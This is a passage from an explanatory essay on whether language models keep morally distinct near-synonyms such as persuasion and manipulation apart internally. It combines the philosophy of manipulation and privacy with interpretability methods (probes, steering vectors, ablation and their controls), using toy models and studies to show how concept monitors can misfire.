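# Do language models keep near-synonymous but morally distinct concepts apart internally?

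## What are near-synonymous but morally distinct concepts, and what would it mean to keep them apart?

Some concepts are close in meaning and appear in the same kinds of sentence, yet people judge them very differently. Persuasion and manipulation both get someone to act by influencing their mind. Privacy and secrecy both keep information from others. Sincere agreement and sycophantic agreement (agreeing in order to please) can both produce the same "yes". A large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, learns these concepts from what people write, and researchers can examine whether it represents the two concepts in a pair separately or as one. This matters because developers detect concepts inside models to monitor them, and strengthen or weaken those concepts to change the models' behaviour. If a model represented persuasion and manipulation as one concept, a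 monitor for manipulation would also flag honest argument, and reducing manipulation would also reduce persuasion.

Suppose Ruth wants her 84-year-old father to stop driving. She tells him that the optician was worried about his eyes, that he has hit the gatepost twice since March, and that she can't sleep when he is out in the car. If all this is true and he sells the car, Ruth has persuaded him. Now suppose she says the same words, but the optician found nothing wrong, she sleeps soundly, and she wants the garage for a tenant. Most people would call this manipulation. Transcripts of the two conversations would be identical, so a reader, human or machine, could tell them apart only from what the surrounding story reveals about Ruth's knowledge and aims.

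### Near-synonyms

In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, Edmonds and Hirst (2002) wanted a translation program to choose the right word among near-synonyms, which they describe as words that are "very similar, but not identical, in meaning" and that a writer cannot freely swap. *Lie*, *untruth* and *fib* all refer to an untrue statement. But a lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, an untruth may come from ignorance, and a fib is deliberate but trivial, perhaps told to save face. Other near-synonyms differ in the attitude they express. A speaker can call the same person *skinny* to disparage them, *thin* to stay neutral or *slim* to compliment them.

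Near-synonyms can differ morally in the facts they describe or in the attitude they express. A lie differs from an innocent untruth in what the speaker knew, which is a matter of fact. *Skinny* and *slim* can describe the same person and differ only in the speaker's attitude. Ruth's two dinners differ at least in the facts.

Edmonds and Hirst explain how words can be close in meaning yet distinct by appealing to granularity, the level of detail at which one describes a meaning. Near-synonyms share a single concept at a coarse grain and differ only at a fine grain. The lexicon they designed therefore links a cluster of near-synonyms to one concept, and each word's entry records how it differs from the others. For instance, *mistake* expresses milder criticism than *blunder*, and the lexicon can record this without an absolute scale of severity. They argue that giving every word its own concept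 would fill the system with nearly identical concepts and still miss the fuzzy differences. They built their model by hand, long before today's language models, so it isn't evidence about what a neural network does, but it suggests that a network might represent near-synonyms with a large shared part and a small difference.

Persuasion and manipulation are near-synonyms only in a looser sense than *fib* and *untruth*, since philosophers usually treat manipulation as a contrary of rational persuasion and would not treat a fib as a contrary of an untruth. Pairs like this are near-synonymous because people use the two concepts in similar contexts and with similar words, even though the concepts differ in moral standing.

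### Thick concepts

Calling someone *manipulative* describes how they exerted influence and usually condemns them for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick" for such concepts in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes *selfish* and *cruel* among its examples and contrasts them with thin concepts such as *bad* and *wrong*, which evaluate with little or no description. A bad act can count as selfish only if the agent put herself first to some degree.

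Philosophers have disputed since the 1950s whether the evaluation can be separated from the description. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. If so, a plain description is enough to yield a condemnation. R. M. Hare replied that an argument of the same form works for ethnic slurs. It would follow from someone's coming from Germany that the slur applies, and the slur brings contempt for Germans, which no fact about birthplace can require. Hare concluded that the evaluation attaches to the word, and that a neutral word with the same descriptive content is always possible, even where English lacks one. It is not clear that this defeats Foot's argument. As she observed, someone who dislikes the word *prune* may insist on calling prunes "dried plums", but they are still prunes.

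John McDowell argues that a descriptive component alone does not determine which acts the word *chaste* applies to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out his argument in two premises. The first is that if a descriptive component alone did determine this, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn that component and then apply the word correctly to new cases. The second is that the outsider could not do this. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which rests on an intuition about what such an outsider could manage. As the encyclopedia points out, someone who accepts the argument can still split *chaste* into a descriptive part and an evaluative part, provided that the evaluative part helps to determine which acts count as chaste.

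These views suggest two different expectations about how a network stores thick concepts, though they don't determine it. If thick concepts split cleanly, a model might represent *manipulation* as a kind of influence plus a general mark of wrongness, and removing the mark would leave something neutral. If they don't split, there is no neutral remainder to find. Either way, an experimenter who finds that a model distinguishes manipulation from persuasion has to ask whether it is distinguishing two kinds of influence or only bad from good.

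### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions into three kinds, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure.

Taken literally, bypassing reason would mean something like effective subliminal advertising. That is too narrow, because Ruth's scheme depends on her father thinking the matter over. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their proposal fits Ruth's second dinner reasonably well, but it has trouble with a teenager who nags for a new phone, since both the tactic and the purpose are obvious. If the idea is loosened to cover any non-rational influence,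 then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation. Massimo Renzo's recent version drops the bypassing altogether and holds that the manipulator exploits the target's own reasoning to make the target fall short in responding to the reasons there are.

Defenders of the trickery account start from deception and widen it. Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago, who feeds Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion, is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether the influencer must regard the belief as faulty or whether it is enough that the belief is in fact faulty. Suppose that at a third dinner Ruth says the same words, but she has misheard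 the optician and passes on the bad news in good faith. She is persuading by the first standard but may be manipulating by the second. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent here. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account "fails where it matters most", although it ranks the account as the most influential.

Pressure accounts of manipulation begin with tactics that involve no deceit. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because her doctor has made clear that he would be upset if she refused. The doctor has neither convinced nor forced her, and Faden and her colleagues place manipulation in this middle ground between persuasion and coercion. A daughter could do the same by telling her father, truthfully, that she will stop bringing the grandchildren round as long as he keeps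 his car. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

Oddly, the word "manipulation" covers both Iago's lies and a teenager's nagging. Joel Rudinow defined it in 1978 as either deception or playing on a person's weakness, which classifies the cases correctly but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that both induce mistakes. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats it as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble the clear cases to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence.

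Philosophers also disagree about how bad manipulation is. Few hold that it is always wrong, all things considered, since an interrogator might manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against manipulation, but one that special settings can defeat and other considerations can outweigh. Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, because so much of it merely eases awkwardness between people. If he is right, the moral gap between the two concepts is narrower than people usually assume.

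These disputes limit what can be counted as an error. If a model doesn't class nagging as manipulation, its answer is consistent with the hidden-influence account, which some philosophers hold, but not with the pressure account. It is also disputed whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by mentioning a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate to steer them towards an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no consensus on when nudges of this kind manipulate. A fair test therefore has to rely on cases like Iago's or Ruth's second dinner, which any credible definition of manipulation should include.

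### Privacy and secrecy

Suppose the optician did find something and wrote about it to Ruth's father, who has never mentioned the letter. Is he keeping the matter private or secret?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy treats privacy and secrecy as overlapping categories. Medical data are private, but many people in a health system know them and few of us would call them secret. State secrets are secret but not private, and a secret diary is both. Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) defines secrecy as intentional concealment and privacy as the condition of being protected from unwanted access by others, whether to one's body, personal information or activities that might draw attention. On her definitions, the father's letter is private, and it also becomes a secret once he hides it under the seed catalogues so that Ruth will not find it.

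In a passage excerpted in Lee's *Bok*, Bok says that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. The sociologists Carol Warren and Barbara Laslett had taken a harder view of secrecy in 1977. They held that privacy and secrecy both deny access to others but differ in the moral standing of what is hidden. Behaviour is private when the people shut out regard it as neutral or good and consent to being shut out, and secret when they would condemn it. On this account, people have a right to privacy but not to secrecy. The category can also change with the audience. A same-sex couple among hostile neighbours has a secret to keep, while the married couple next door, who conceal just as much, have privacy. History Workshop, discussing Deborah Cohen's book *Family Secrets*, likewise says the obvious distinction is one of value rather than process, and adds that the contrast is historically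 specific and unstable.

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, not on whether it is hidden. Every social setting has norms about what information may pass, about whom, from whom to whom, and on what terms, and a flow that breaks those norms is a breach of privacy. The optician may write to the father's doctor, but writing to his car insurer without asking would breach his privacy, even though the facts are the same. *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology* (Klitgaard and Fessler, 2026) offers some support from ordinary judgment. In two studies, 425 and 120 participants in the United States evaluated short stories in which information changed hands. Their evaluations depended on whether someone had acquired the information intentionally, how far it then spread, and a person's position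 in the exchange, which fits an account based on flow. However, the ratings concern only privacy, so they don't clarify how it differs from secrecy.

The border between privacy and secrecy is contested even for trivial examples. David Matheson, writing about privacy, mentions how much cream he takes in his coffee at the office and a surprise gift he is planning, neither of which his wife knows about. Dentith (2023), in *Secrets and Privacy*, objects that both are secrets. For Dentith, privacy concerns personal matters and is mostly passive, so staying quiet is often enough, while secrecy can concern anything and requires active concealment. The psychologist Slepian (2024) rejects that requirement and defines secrecy as an intention, because people who cheat on a partner and decide at once to tell nobody have a secret before any occasion to conceal it comes up. The law-review essay *Privacy,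 Surveillance, and Law* treats privacy, in the sense most relevant to its argument, as secrecy, meaning an interest in concealing personal information. A model that merged the two concepts would therefore match at least one serious author's usage.

The moral contrast between secrecy and privacy is weaker than the one between persuasion and manipulation. Keeping a gift secret to surprise someone is blameless, and the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon argued that appeals to privacy have served to cover up violence against women at home. People tend to be more suspicious of secrecy than of privacy, but a test that scored every secret as bad and every private matter as good would be testing a stereotype.

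### Activations, directions and three kinds of separation

Testing whether a model keeps such concepts apart requires comparing something inside it, such as its activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an activation is the list of numbers, often thousands, that represents a piece of text at a given layer. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads and adds to a running activation called the residual stream.

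A direction is a line through the space of possible activations along which researchers assume a concept varies. One simple way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation on contrast texts from the mean activation on texts that contain the concept, which gives the difference-in-means vector. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

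A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Directional ablation is a form of steering that removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers try to work out what it represents.

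With these tools, "apart" can mean three things. Two concepts have decodable separation if a probe can distinguish them on new texts. They have geometric separation if their directions point different ways. They have causal separation if steering one leaves the other unchanged. Two concepts are entangled if reading or steering one also reads or steers the other. A side effect is a change that steering causes in a behaviour other than the one it targets.

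These three measure different things, as a toy example shows. Suppose an activation consists of only three numbers and neutral texts average (0, 0, 0), so that a concept's difference-in-means vector is the average activation of its texts.

In model A, persuasion texts average (10, 1, 0) and manipulation texts average (10, 0, 1), and individual texts differ from their average by only about 0.1 in each number. A probe that checks whether the second number is larger than the third is almost always right. But the cosine similarity of the two average vectors is 100/101, or about 0.99. Suppose also that later layers use only the first number, and that raising it makes the output both more persuasive and more manipulative. Steering with either vector then increases both behaviours. Model A therefore has decodable separation but neither of the other two kinds.

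Model B separates persuasion and manipulation only geometrically. Its averages are (0, 1, 0) for persuasion and (0, 0, 1) for manipulation, so the two directions are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. But single texts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 in every number. If that scatter is normally distributed, even the best possible probe is right only about 51 per cent of the time. Later layers add the second and third numbers, and the total drives both behaviours, so steering one concept also moves the other.

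Model C combines the averages of model A with the scatter of model B. Its directions nearly coincide, and a probe does little better than chance. The model can still separate the two concepts, but only causally. If later layers ignore the first number, use the second to drive persuasion, and use the third to drive manipulation, then adding the persuasion vector makes the output more persuasive without making it more or less manipulative.

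Real activations are far messier than model A's, but the lexicon of Edmonds and Hirst would lead one to expect near-synonyms to have a large shared part and a small difference, as they do in model A. A developer who saw only model A's excellent probe score might decide that ablating the manipulation direction was safe. Doing so would cut the first number of an average persuasion text from 10 to about 0.1, and the model would also lose its ability to persuade honestly.

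## How can separation inside a model be measured?

Models A, B and C had known averages and scatter. For a real model, researchers have to estimate both from a limited number of texts, in a space with thousands of dimensions. The separation they measure depends a good deal on how they make those estimates.

### From texts to directions

Let x be the activation of a text at a chosen layer, usually the one at its last token (a token is a word or part of a word). The difference-in-means vector for manipulation is

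v = (mean of x over manipulation texts) − (mean of x over contrast texts)

Dividing v by its length |v| gives a direction d of length 1. Each text's readout for manipulation is the projection d · x, a score found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products.

Subtracting the means has a good argument behind it. If every manipulative text differed from its contrast text by exactly the same vector, subtraction would recover that vector, as Im and Li point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025). A common alternative is to find the direction in which the differences vary most, but this would find nothing here because identical differences do not vary.

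A logistic probe also yields a direction, w. It turns an activation into a probability,

P(manipulation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

and training adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why w can separate the classes better than v: training uses every activation, while v depends only on the two averages. Often the two directions nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.99 between them for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model it was only 0.80, and there the honest and dishonest texts overlapped more.

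The formula for cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Researchers can also transfer a probe from one concept to another. They train it to distinguish manipulative text from neutral text, freeze w and b, and run it on new persuasion texts. If it classifies them as manipulative, it has detected something that the two concepts share. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) use a graded version of this test. They wrote sentences whose moral and grammatical quality varied independently, projected each one onto a morality vector and a grammaticality vector, and checked whether the two sets of projections correlated.

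Reading a concept does not change the model, so testing causal separation takes an intervention. Steering by addition replaces x with

x + a d

where a sets the strength. Directional ablation replaces x with

x − α (d · x) d

At α = 1, which Cho and colleagues call single ablation, the projection on d drops to zero. At α = 2, or double ablation, it keeps its size but changes sign. Despite its name, double ablation acts on only one direction, and it is closer to reversing a concept than to deleting it. Cho and colleagues relied on it because single ablation gave unreliable results for morality, though they are unsure why it did.

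### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, influence and honesty. Neutral texts average (0, 0), persuasion texts (4, 1) and manipulation texts (4, −1). Within each group, texts are normally distributed around the group's average, with a standard deviation of 1 in influence.

With neutral text as the contrast, the two difference-in-means vectors are (4, 1) and (4, −1), and their cosine is

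(4 × 4 + 1 × (−1)) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17, or about 0.88

How accurately a probe can tell persuasion from manipulation depends on how much honesty varies around each concept's average. Only honesty distinguishes the two concepts, so the best probe checks whether honesty is above or below zero, and each average is 1 away from that boundary. If honesty has a standard deviation of 0.25, the boundary is four standard deviations from each average and the probe errs about three times in 100,000. If the standard deviation is 1, the probe is right about 84 per cent of the time, although the cosine is 0.88 in both cases.

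Transfer changes even more. A probe trained to distinguish manipulation from neutral text will find the best direction for doing so if it has enough data. When both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, that direction is (4, −1), and the probe flags about 94 per cent of persuasion texts as manipulation. When honesty has a standard deviation of 0.25, a given difference in honesty is much stronger evidence, so the best direction becomes (4, −16). The average persuasion text then scores 4 × 4 − 16 × 1 = 0, the same as the average neutral text, and the probe flags only about 0.2 per cent of persuasion texts.

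By the same reasoning, the best probe for persuasion against neutral text now points along (4, 16). Its cosine with the manipulation probe is −0.88, so the two concepts look almost opposite when compared by their probes, even though their difference-in-means vectors from the same activations are almost identical. A cosine between concepts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced the vectors.

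The effect of steering also depends on the vector. A step of length 1 along manipulation-minus-neutral raises the manipulation readout by 1 and the persuasion readout by 0.88. A step of the same length along manipulation-minus-persuasion raises the manipulation readout by only 0.24 and lowers the persuasion readout by 0.24, so it shifts the balance between the two concepts without adding much of either.

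As in model A, ablation along manipulation-minus-neutral also damages persuasion. A single ablation moves the average persuasion text from (4, 1) to about (0.47, 1.88) and lowers its persuasion readout from 4.12 to 0.91. A double ablation lowers that readout to −2.30. Ablating along honesty leaves influence unchanged. A single ablation moves both averages to (4, 0), which erases the difference between the concepts. A double ablation moves the average persuasion text to (4, −1), the average for manipulation texts, so a developer who used it to remove manipulation would add manipulation to honest arguments.

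### The choice of contrast

The toy model is the same in every row of this table, and only the texts that the researcher subtracts differ. The third column compares the manipulation vector with a persuasion vector built in the corresponding way. The last column uses the persuasion readout against neutral text in every row.

| Contrast for manipulation | Manipulation vector | Cosine with persuasion | Effect of a unit step on the persuasion readout |
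|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | (4, −1) | 0.88 | +0.88 |
| Persuasion and neutral text, pooled equally | (2, −1.5) | 0.28 | +0.63 |
| Persuasion | (0, −2) | −1 | −0.24 |

A contrast with neutral text keeps whatever the concepts have in common, here the 4 in influence. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) measured how large this common part can be for mathematical concepts such as *group*, *ring* and *metric space* in four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When Gangloff subtracted a single baseline, either non-mathematical text or generic mathematics, the average cosine between two concepts' vectors was 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model and baseline. Even unrelated concepts had nearly parallel vectors. When Gangloff instead subtracted the mean over all the concepts, which is called centring, the average cosine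 fell to about 0.

Centring also made the vectors better at distinguishing related structures from unrelated ones. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Gangloff scored texts about one mathematical structure on the vector of a more general structure that includes it, as topological spaces include metric spaces. With the non-mathematical baseline, the texts scored 0.98 times as high as the general structure's own texts, but they also reached 0.91 on the vectors of unrelated structures. After centring, the figures were 0.76 and −0.03. Mathematics is very different from persuasion, but two concepts that both involve influencing a person presumably share at least as much as two mathematical concepts do.

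The average of 0 is not a discovery about the models, as Gangloff notes. Suppose there are k groups of equal size and each vector is one group's mean minus the mean of all the other groups. These k vectors always sum to zero. If they all have length L, the squared length of their sum is

kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average cosine) = 0

so the average cosine must be −1/(k − 1). For 136 concepts, the number behind Gangloff's averages, that is −0.007. For vectors of five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, it would be −0.25, and a mildly negative average would be no sign that the model opposes one foundation to another. For two groups the cosine is −1 whatever the model represents. Individual pairs can still be informative when k is large, since some will lie well above the average and others below it.

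None of these contrasts suits every purpose. Comparing each concept with neutral text shows how much the two share, and comparing them with each other shows whether anything separates them. But a probe that distinguishes manipulation from persuasion makes a poor monitor on its own. In the toy model, neutral texts average zero in honesty, which is on the probe's boundary, so the probe would flag half of them as manipulation.

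### False positives and their controls

A typical model of 8 billion parameters has 4,096 numbers in each activation, and experimenters often have only a few hundred texts. A flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points according to any labelling, provided the points are in general position (roughly, no unusual number of them line up). A probe could therefore score 100 per cent in training even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Even with about 8,200 texts, a random labelling has roughly an even chance of being separable. Training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model separates two concepts, and the basic control is to test the probe on new texts. If the texts come in matched pairs, like Ruth's two dinners, both members of a pair have to go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, the probe may score well by detecting the story rather than the concept.

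Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a stricter test. For their control task, they gave each word the same random label everywhere it appeared and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that low selectivity leaves a result ambiguous, because the probe may have exploited spurious features.

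Shuffling the labels serves the same purpose. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with ten permutations, on networks trained on artificial sequence tasks. On parity, where the label is odd or even, control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored at least 99.97 per cent.

Difference-in-means vectors are prone to data leakage. A text used to compute the average will project strongly onto the resulting vector because the text's own activations are part of it. Gangloff shows that this inflates scores even for random activations. To avoid this, Gangloff recomputes each vector without the text being scored.

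A probe can succeed on giveaway words alone, even on new texts, if those words run through the whole dataset. Stories about manipulation, for example, may contain *trick* and *pretend* more often than stories about persuasion. One control is to train a second classifier on word counts and see how well it does without the model. Gangloff did this for every result. Concept vectors reflected how closely two mathematical concepts are related, but word statistics did so at least as well, and the pattern disappeared once Gangloff removed what the words explained. On another task, a probe on activations could tell whether an object, such as the integers, was an instance of a structure, such as a ring, while the same probe on word statistics failed. Another control is to paraphrase the texts and test the probe again, and some probes for ethical judgment have failed such tests.

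Labels can also correlate with properties other than wording, such as how likely the model finds the text. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined steering vectors made by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for correct ones. When the experimenters reversed which answers the model found more likely but kept the labels the same, the vectors pointed the opposite way along the direction they measured. The vectors therefore tracked likelihood at least as much as correctness. Similarly, if manipulative dialogue is less common than honest dialogue in a model's training data, a manipulation vector could reflect rarity. Experimenters can control for this by balancing likelihood across the two classes.

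Interpreting the cosine between two directions requires a low and a high reference value. The low one is the cosine expected by chance. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above baseline only if it exceeds 2/√d, or about 0.031 in this case. A cosine of 0.05 can therefore pass a significance test even though the two directions are almost perpendicular.

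A concept's similarity to itself, measured on separate data, sets the top of the scale for judging its similarity to other concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built each emotion's direction in a speech model twice, from separate halves of ten speakers. The two directions for *angry* had a cosine of 0.65, while *angry* in one half matched *surprise* in the other at 0.60. *Happy* matched itself at 0.60 and *surprise* at 0.59. Without this split-half comparison, the 0.60 between *angry* and *surprise* would have looked like clear evidence of a difference. These emotions were about as similar to a neighbouring emotion as to themselves, and steering towards them tended to miss the target. *Sad* matched itself far better than it matched any other emotion, and steering towards it reached the target. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the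 same speakers' voices for both.

A vector computed from enough examples can be stable across samples and still change substantially with the prompt format. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from one sample to the next. With 200 to 500, the cosine between them exceeded 0.99. But when they kept the same examples and changed the prompt format, for instance by adding an instruction, cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. All of these are lower than the 0.88 between persuasion and manipulation in the toy model. A low cosine between two concepts is therefore weak evidence of separation if their prompts had different formats.

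The usual control for steering is a push of the same strength in a random direction, because any push disturbs a model to some extent. Researchers should also check whether steering affects unrelated abilities. Cho and colleagues found that ablating their value vectors did not alter the model's ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

Judging steering by the readout of the vector used to steer is also risky. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", Gangloff raised a concept's readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but a separate language model that compared the texts detected no more of the concept in them. Inserting one sentence about the concept moved the readout by only 0.15 standard deviations, yet the judge model detected it. At high steering strengths, the text became incoherent, and subtracting a concept's vector raised its readout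 by 28 to 209 standard deviations. Emotions are much easier to steer than mathematical concepts, so this failure may not recur with manipulation, but the toy model's +0.88 is also a readout, not a measurement of behaviour.

Another weakness of ablation is that removing one direction can leave behaviour unchanged even though the model uses the concept, because the model may carry the same information along several directions. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the concept is still there.

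### The best probe is not the best steering direction

The toy model has two natural directions for separating manipulation from neutral text, the mean difference (4, −1) and the tilted probe (4, −16), and either could be used for steering. Researchers have often steered with a probe's direction, assuming that the direction that best detects a concept will also best change it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this assumption.

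They built a continuous family of directions between the two. Write Δμ for the difference between the class means and Σ for the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how texts of the same class scatter. Each member of the family is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions with a lot of scatter, and this is what tilts (4, −1) to (4, −16). With few texts and many dimensions Σ has no inverse, and adding λI solves that problem. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives back Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average scatter per dimension, so that they can compare models.

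They tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The concepts included truthfulness, using true and false answers to the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. They also scored each direction by how well it steered the model. For truthfulness, they measured how far it shifted the model towards the true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment, how far it shifted the model towards words like *great* over words like *terrible*.

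A direction can look strong merely because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, K. K is how much steering changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral text, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions without and with steering, averaged over 200 sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing and steering worked best with different directions. Probing peaked near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at Δμ. Steering peaked much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ at equal K, and no direction in the family clearly steered better than Δμ.

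The results were less clear for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as Δμ and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56 per cent better. However, the probe had been given the first 120 words of each review, while steering began from a prompt with only the first 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompts for both, the direction at λ = τ had 22 to 54 per cent of the effect of Δμ. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained in all six combinations.

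It also held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ did not steer truthfulness at all. Rotating the activation instead of adding to it gave the same pattern in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare. The stronger claim, that some intermediate direction beats Δμ, held for some combinations of concept, layer and steering method but not others.

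Part of the explanation is that a probe can benefit from numbers unrelated to the concept. Suppose one number contains the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first gives an excellent detector, but changing the second does nothing to the model's use of the concept. Sadeghi and Becker tried to predict the steering results by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ matters. Directions at the probe end had cosines of just 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on K allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. They correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six combinations, but underestimated the effects in Gemma and some of those for sentiment.

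In one extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness steered the model despite being almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596. Braun and colleagues, however, saw stronger steering on datasets where the mean difference separated the classes well. Good separation may therefore predict which behaviours are easy to steer without being necessary for steering any particular one. Steering that works on average can also fail on individual texts. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, steering moved about a third of samples the wrong way, and the proportion ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

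Sadeghi and Becker then carried directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. But nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance, and the maps fitted the concept texts poorly, which may account for some of the loss. Sentiment vectors carried into Gemma produced 72 and 70 per cent of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference, even though their cosines with it were only −0.17 and −0.02.

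*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which a vector from one set of questions aligned with none of the vectors from other sets but still changed behaviour on one of those sets. That vector came from a much earlier layer, so its cosines are hard to interpret. Still, these cases show that a low cosine doesn't prove causal separation, and experiments have to establish how well cosines predict side effects.

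Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", a direction that separates questions a model could not answer correctly from those it could. The share of wrong answers that a model replaced with "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points for answers it had given inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points for answers it had repeated consistently. For this concept, the steering effects of the probe and the mean difference differed less clearly, and the probe was clearly weaker only in Llama.

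This study tested steering on opposites, namely true and false answers and good and bad reviews, but not on near-synonyms. It also limited side effects on neutral sentences rather than on a neighbouring concept. This difference matters in the toy model, where a unit step along (4, −1) raises the manipulation readout by 1 and the persuasion readout by 0.88, while a unit step along the probe direction (4, −16) raises manipulation by 0.47 and leaves persuasion unchanged. If real near-synonyms were like this, the probe direction would be a weaker but safer steering tool. Measuring K on persuasion texts instead of neutral ones could test this.

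## How well do models separate near-synonyms when morality is not at issue?

A model that confused persuasion with manipulation might be insensitive to the moral difference, or it might be bad at telling close meanings apart. We can't tell which without knowing how well models separate near-synonyms such as *big* and *large*, whose difference has no moral weight. The evidence on this is mostly indirect.

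### Recognising synonyms

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise how two words are related. They took 5,000 word pairs from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. The pairs were divided equally among five relations: synonyms (*happy*, *joyful*), antonyms (*happy*, *sad*), pairs whose second word is more general (*dog*, *animal*), pairs whose second word is more specific (*dog*, *beagle*), and unrelated words. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "A and B are connected". From the activations averaged over the sentence, the probes predicted which of the five relations held, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new words in three models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B.

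| Relation | Pythia-70M, best layer | GPT-2, best layer | Llama, best layer | Llama, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| More general | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| More specific | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

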